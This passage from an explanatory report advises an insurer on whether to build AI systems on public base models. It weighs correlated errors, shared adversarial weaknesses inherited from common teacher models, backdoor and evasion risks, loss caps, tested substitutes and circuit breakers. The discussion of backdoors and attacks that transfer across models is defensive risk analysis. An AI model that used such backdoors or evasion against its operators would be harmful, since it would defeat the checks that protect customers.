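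Models built on different base models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points more. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

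Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would also tend to pick those. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar weakness. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so two models that always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

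Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about attacks in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They estimated how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. A low number means the models share weaknesses. The table gives the averages for two groups of language models, before and after training on answers from other companies' models.

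| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Models with different bases can therefore share weaknesses because they learned from the same teacher. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the average model's resistance fell by only 5.3%. A company that tested each model separately would have missed most of the change. The counts come from an approximate search, which may overstate how many attacks are necessary. The experiment also did not compare models with and without a common base.

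### How concentrated reuse is

A few base models account for most of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models (1.26%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) examined new models made from about 1,500 leading open language models. In February 2026, 69% of these new models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and 11% from Meta's Llama.

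Squaring each family's share and adding the results gives the chance that two models picked at random belong to the same family. Qwen and Llama alone contribute

0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49

so two new fine-tuned models had at least a 49% chance of sharing a family. That does not mean they had a 49% chance of sharing a flaw. Qwen3 alone includes 66 models, and a backdoor in one need not be in the others. Lambert and Brand also relied on uploaders to name the base, and could not count models that companies keep private, such as the insurer's.

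Reuse looks much less concentrated across all types of model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models that handle text, pictures, sound and video. Concentration fell sharply after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of recent downloads, and no single model had more than about 3%. The shares of the ten most popular recent models imply a less than 1% chance that two random downloads were of the same model. However, this figure counts a repackaged copy as a separate model, although it contains the same weights and may have the same flaws. An insurer choosing a language model should therefore expect to share its base with many others, but it has more variety to choose from for the damage classifier.

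Switching to a closed service would not stop many organisations from depending on the same supplier. In a survey of financial firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 countries, 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI (Global News, *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns*, 2026). They may also use other providers, so this figure is not OpenAI's market share. A closed service can also go down for every customer at once, while downloaded copies of an open model keep running. However, faults in a closed model are easier to repair.

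### Sorting uses into tiers

An organisation with dozens of AI systems cannot study each one this closely. It can instead sort them by how much damage a failure could do and how much an attacker would gain, then require a wider margin where both are high. The amounts below are examples for an insurer that can afford to lose $3 million in one failure.

| Tier | Damage before any caps | Attacker's motive | Condition for using a public base |
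|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $500,000 | Little to gain | Net gain is positive at the middle estimates |
| Middle | Up to $3 million | Some gain, but an employee checks the result | Net gain stays positive if any one probability is at its high estimate |
| High | More than $3 million, or direct payment to the attacker | Strong | Net gain is positive with every probability at its high estimate, and caps keep any one failure below $3 million |

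If the damage and the motive point to different tiers, the insurer should use the higher one. The claims system belongs in the top tier because a backdoor in it could cost $10 million. Without a cap on backdoor losses, it fails the test by $20,000. A $3 million cap raises its net gain at the high estimates to $50,000, so it passes. The cost of the cap does not affect this comparison because the insurer would pay it with either option.

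Complexity is a poor basis for sorting models by risk. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members of the AI Consortium, a British group co-chaired by financial regulators, said that firms often classify generative AI systems as high risk under the rules for banks' models, which can make it harder to match controls to the risk. One member questioned whether complexity alone should decide the classification. A language model with billions of weights that only searches a staff handbook may pose less risk than a much simpler model that decides which claims to pay.

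#### An internal search tool

Suppose the insurer wants a language model to help employees find passages in its manuals. A public base model would save $60,000 a year compared with a closed service and need $15,000 of controls. Few outsiders can reach the tool, and someone who fooled it would gain little. The insurer estimates the added expected losses (the figures are again invented) as 1% × $20,000 for evasion, 0.3% × $100,000 for a backdoor and 1.9% × $500,000 for a malicious file. These add up to $10,000, so the net gain is $35,000. With the high probabilities from the earlier table, the net gain would still be $15,000.

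The malicious file accounts for 95% of the expected loss, because malware can harm the computer whatever the model is for. If the tool ran on a machine with access to customers' records and a malicious file could cost $2 million, the net gain would fall to $6,500. A low-risk tool can therefore do without expensive tests against adversarial inputs, but the insurer still needs to check the tool's files and keep it away from sensitive systems.

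#### A fraud filter

In contrast, criminals make money each time they get past a fraud filter, can try again under other names, and can sell a method that works. The insurer could have employees review large claims, which would limit the loss from evasion to $2 million. With a closed service, this would reduce the expected loss by 2% × $8 million = $160,000. If the reviews cost $100,000, the insurer would want them with either option, so their cost wouldn't affect the comparison.

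With these reviews and the $3 million cap on backdoor losses, the public base yields a net gain of $153,000 at the middle estimates but a net loss of $250,000 at the high ones, so it fails the top-tier test. The high estimate of evasion is safer to plan with, because criminals have a constant reason to attack the filter. The insurer would do better with a closed service, or with a small model trained privately on its claims records if that catches enough fraud. The insurer could reconsider the public base if tests showed that attacks computed on it hardly ever worked.

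### Keeping a tested substitute

The insurer needs something to switch to if it has to withdraw a model. Suppose each day without the claims system would cost it $20,000. Arranging a replacement would take 14 days, but a substitute that the insurer had already tested could take over in one, saving $260,000 per withdrawal. If the insurer expects to withdraw the model once in 20 years, it can justify spending up to $13,000 a year on keeping the substitute ready.

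The substitute should be as different from the main model as possible. If each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, both fail in one year in 2,500. If the substitute instead fails in half the years when the main model does, both fail in one year in 100. Using another developer's base probably helps, but the evidence on shared mistakes and shared teachers suggests that the failures would still not be independent. Two models that the insurer fine-tuned on the same poisoned claims could also have the same backdoor, even if their bases are unrelated. People working from written rules are a slower substitute, but an attack computed on a public model is unlikely to fool them in the same way.

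Testing has to include the switch to the substitute. The insurer could run the substitute on real claims for one day every three months to check whether the software still connects and employees remember what to do. In February, members of the AI Consortium suggested that, for some higher-risk uses, firms might set circuit breakers in advance, which are conditions that automatically stop a system. An insurer could have its fraud filter stop approving claims once payments reach twice the usual daily total. A breaker that trips too easily would delay honest customers, so the insurer should first check how often it would have tripped in the past year.

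### When to review the decision

The insurer should repeat the calculation at least once a year, and sooner if one of its figures changes. The most obvious reason to repeat it early is new evidence about attacks, such as a published method that works on the insurer's base model, a warning about one of the model's files or a confirmed fraud against a competitor that uses the same model. If this evidence pushes a probability past its break-even value, the insurer should switch to the substitute while it investigates.

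A change in use matters just as much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that deploying a model in a different environment can significantly change its risk, even if its capabilities stay the same. If someone connects the search tool to customers' records, or lets the letter-writing model send its replies without approval, the system may belong in a higher tier even though the model is unchanged. These changes are easy to miss because they often look like small improvements. The insurer could require each system's owner to report any new data source, permission or group of users before it goes live.

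Prices can change the answer too. If the closed provider cut its charges enough to reduce the claims system's saving from $400,000 to $200,000, the net gain at the middle estimates would fall from $192,000 to −$8,000. Security staff would have no reason to notice the price cut, so whoever pays the bills should take part in the review.
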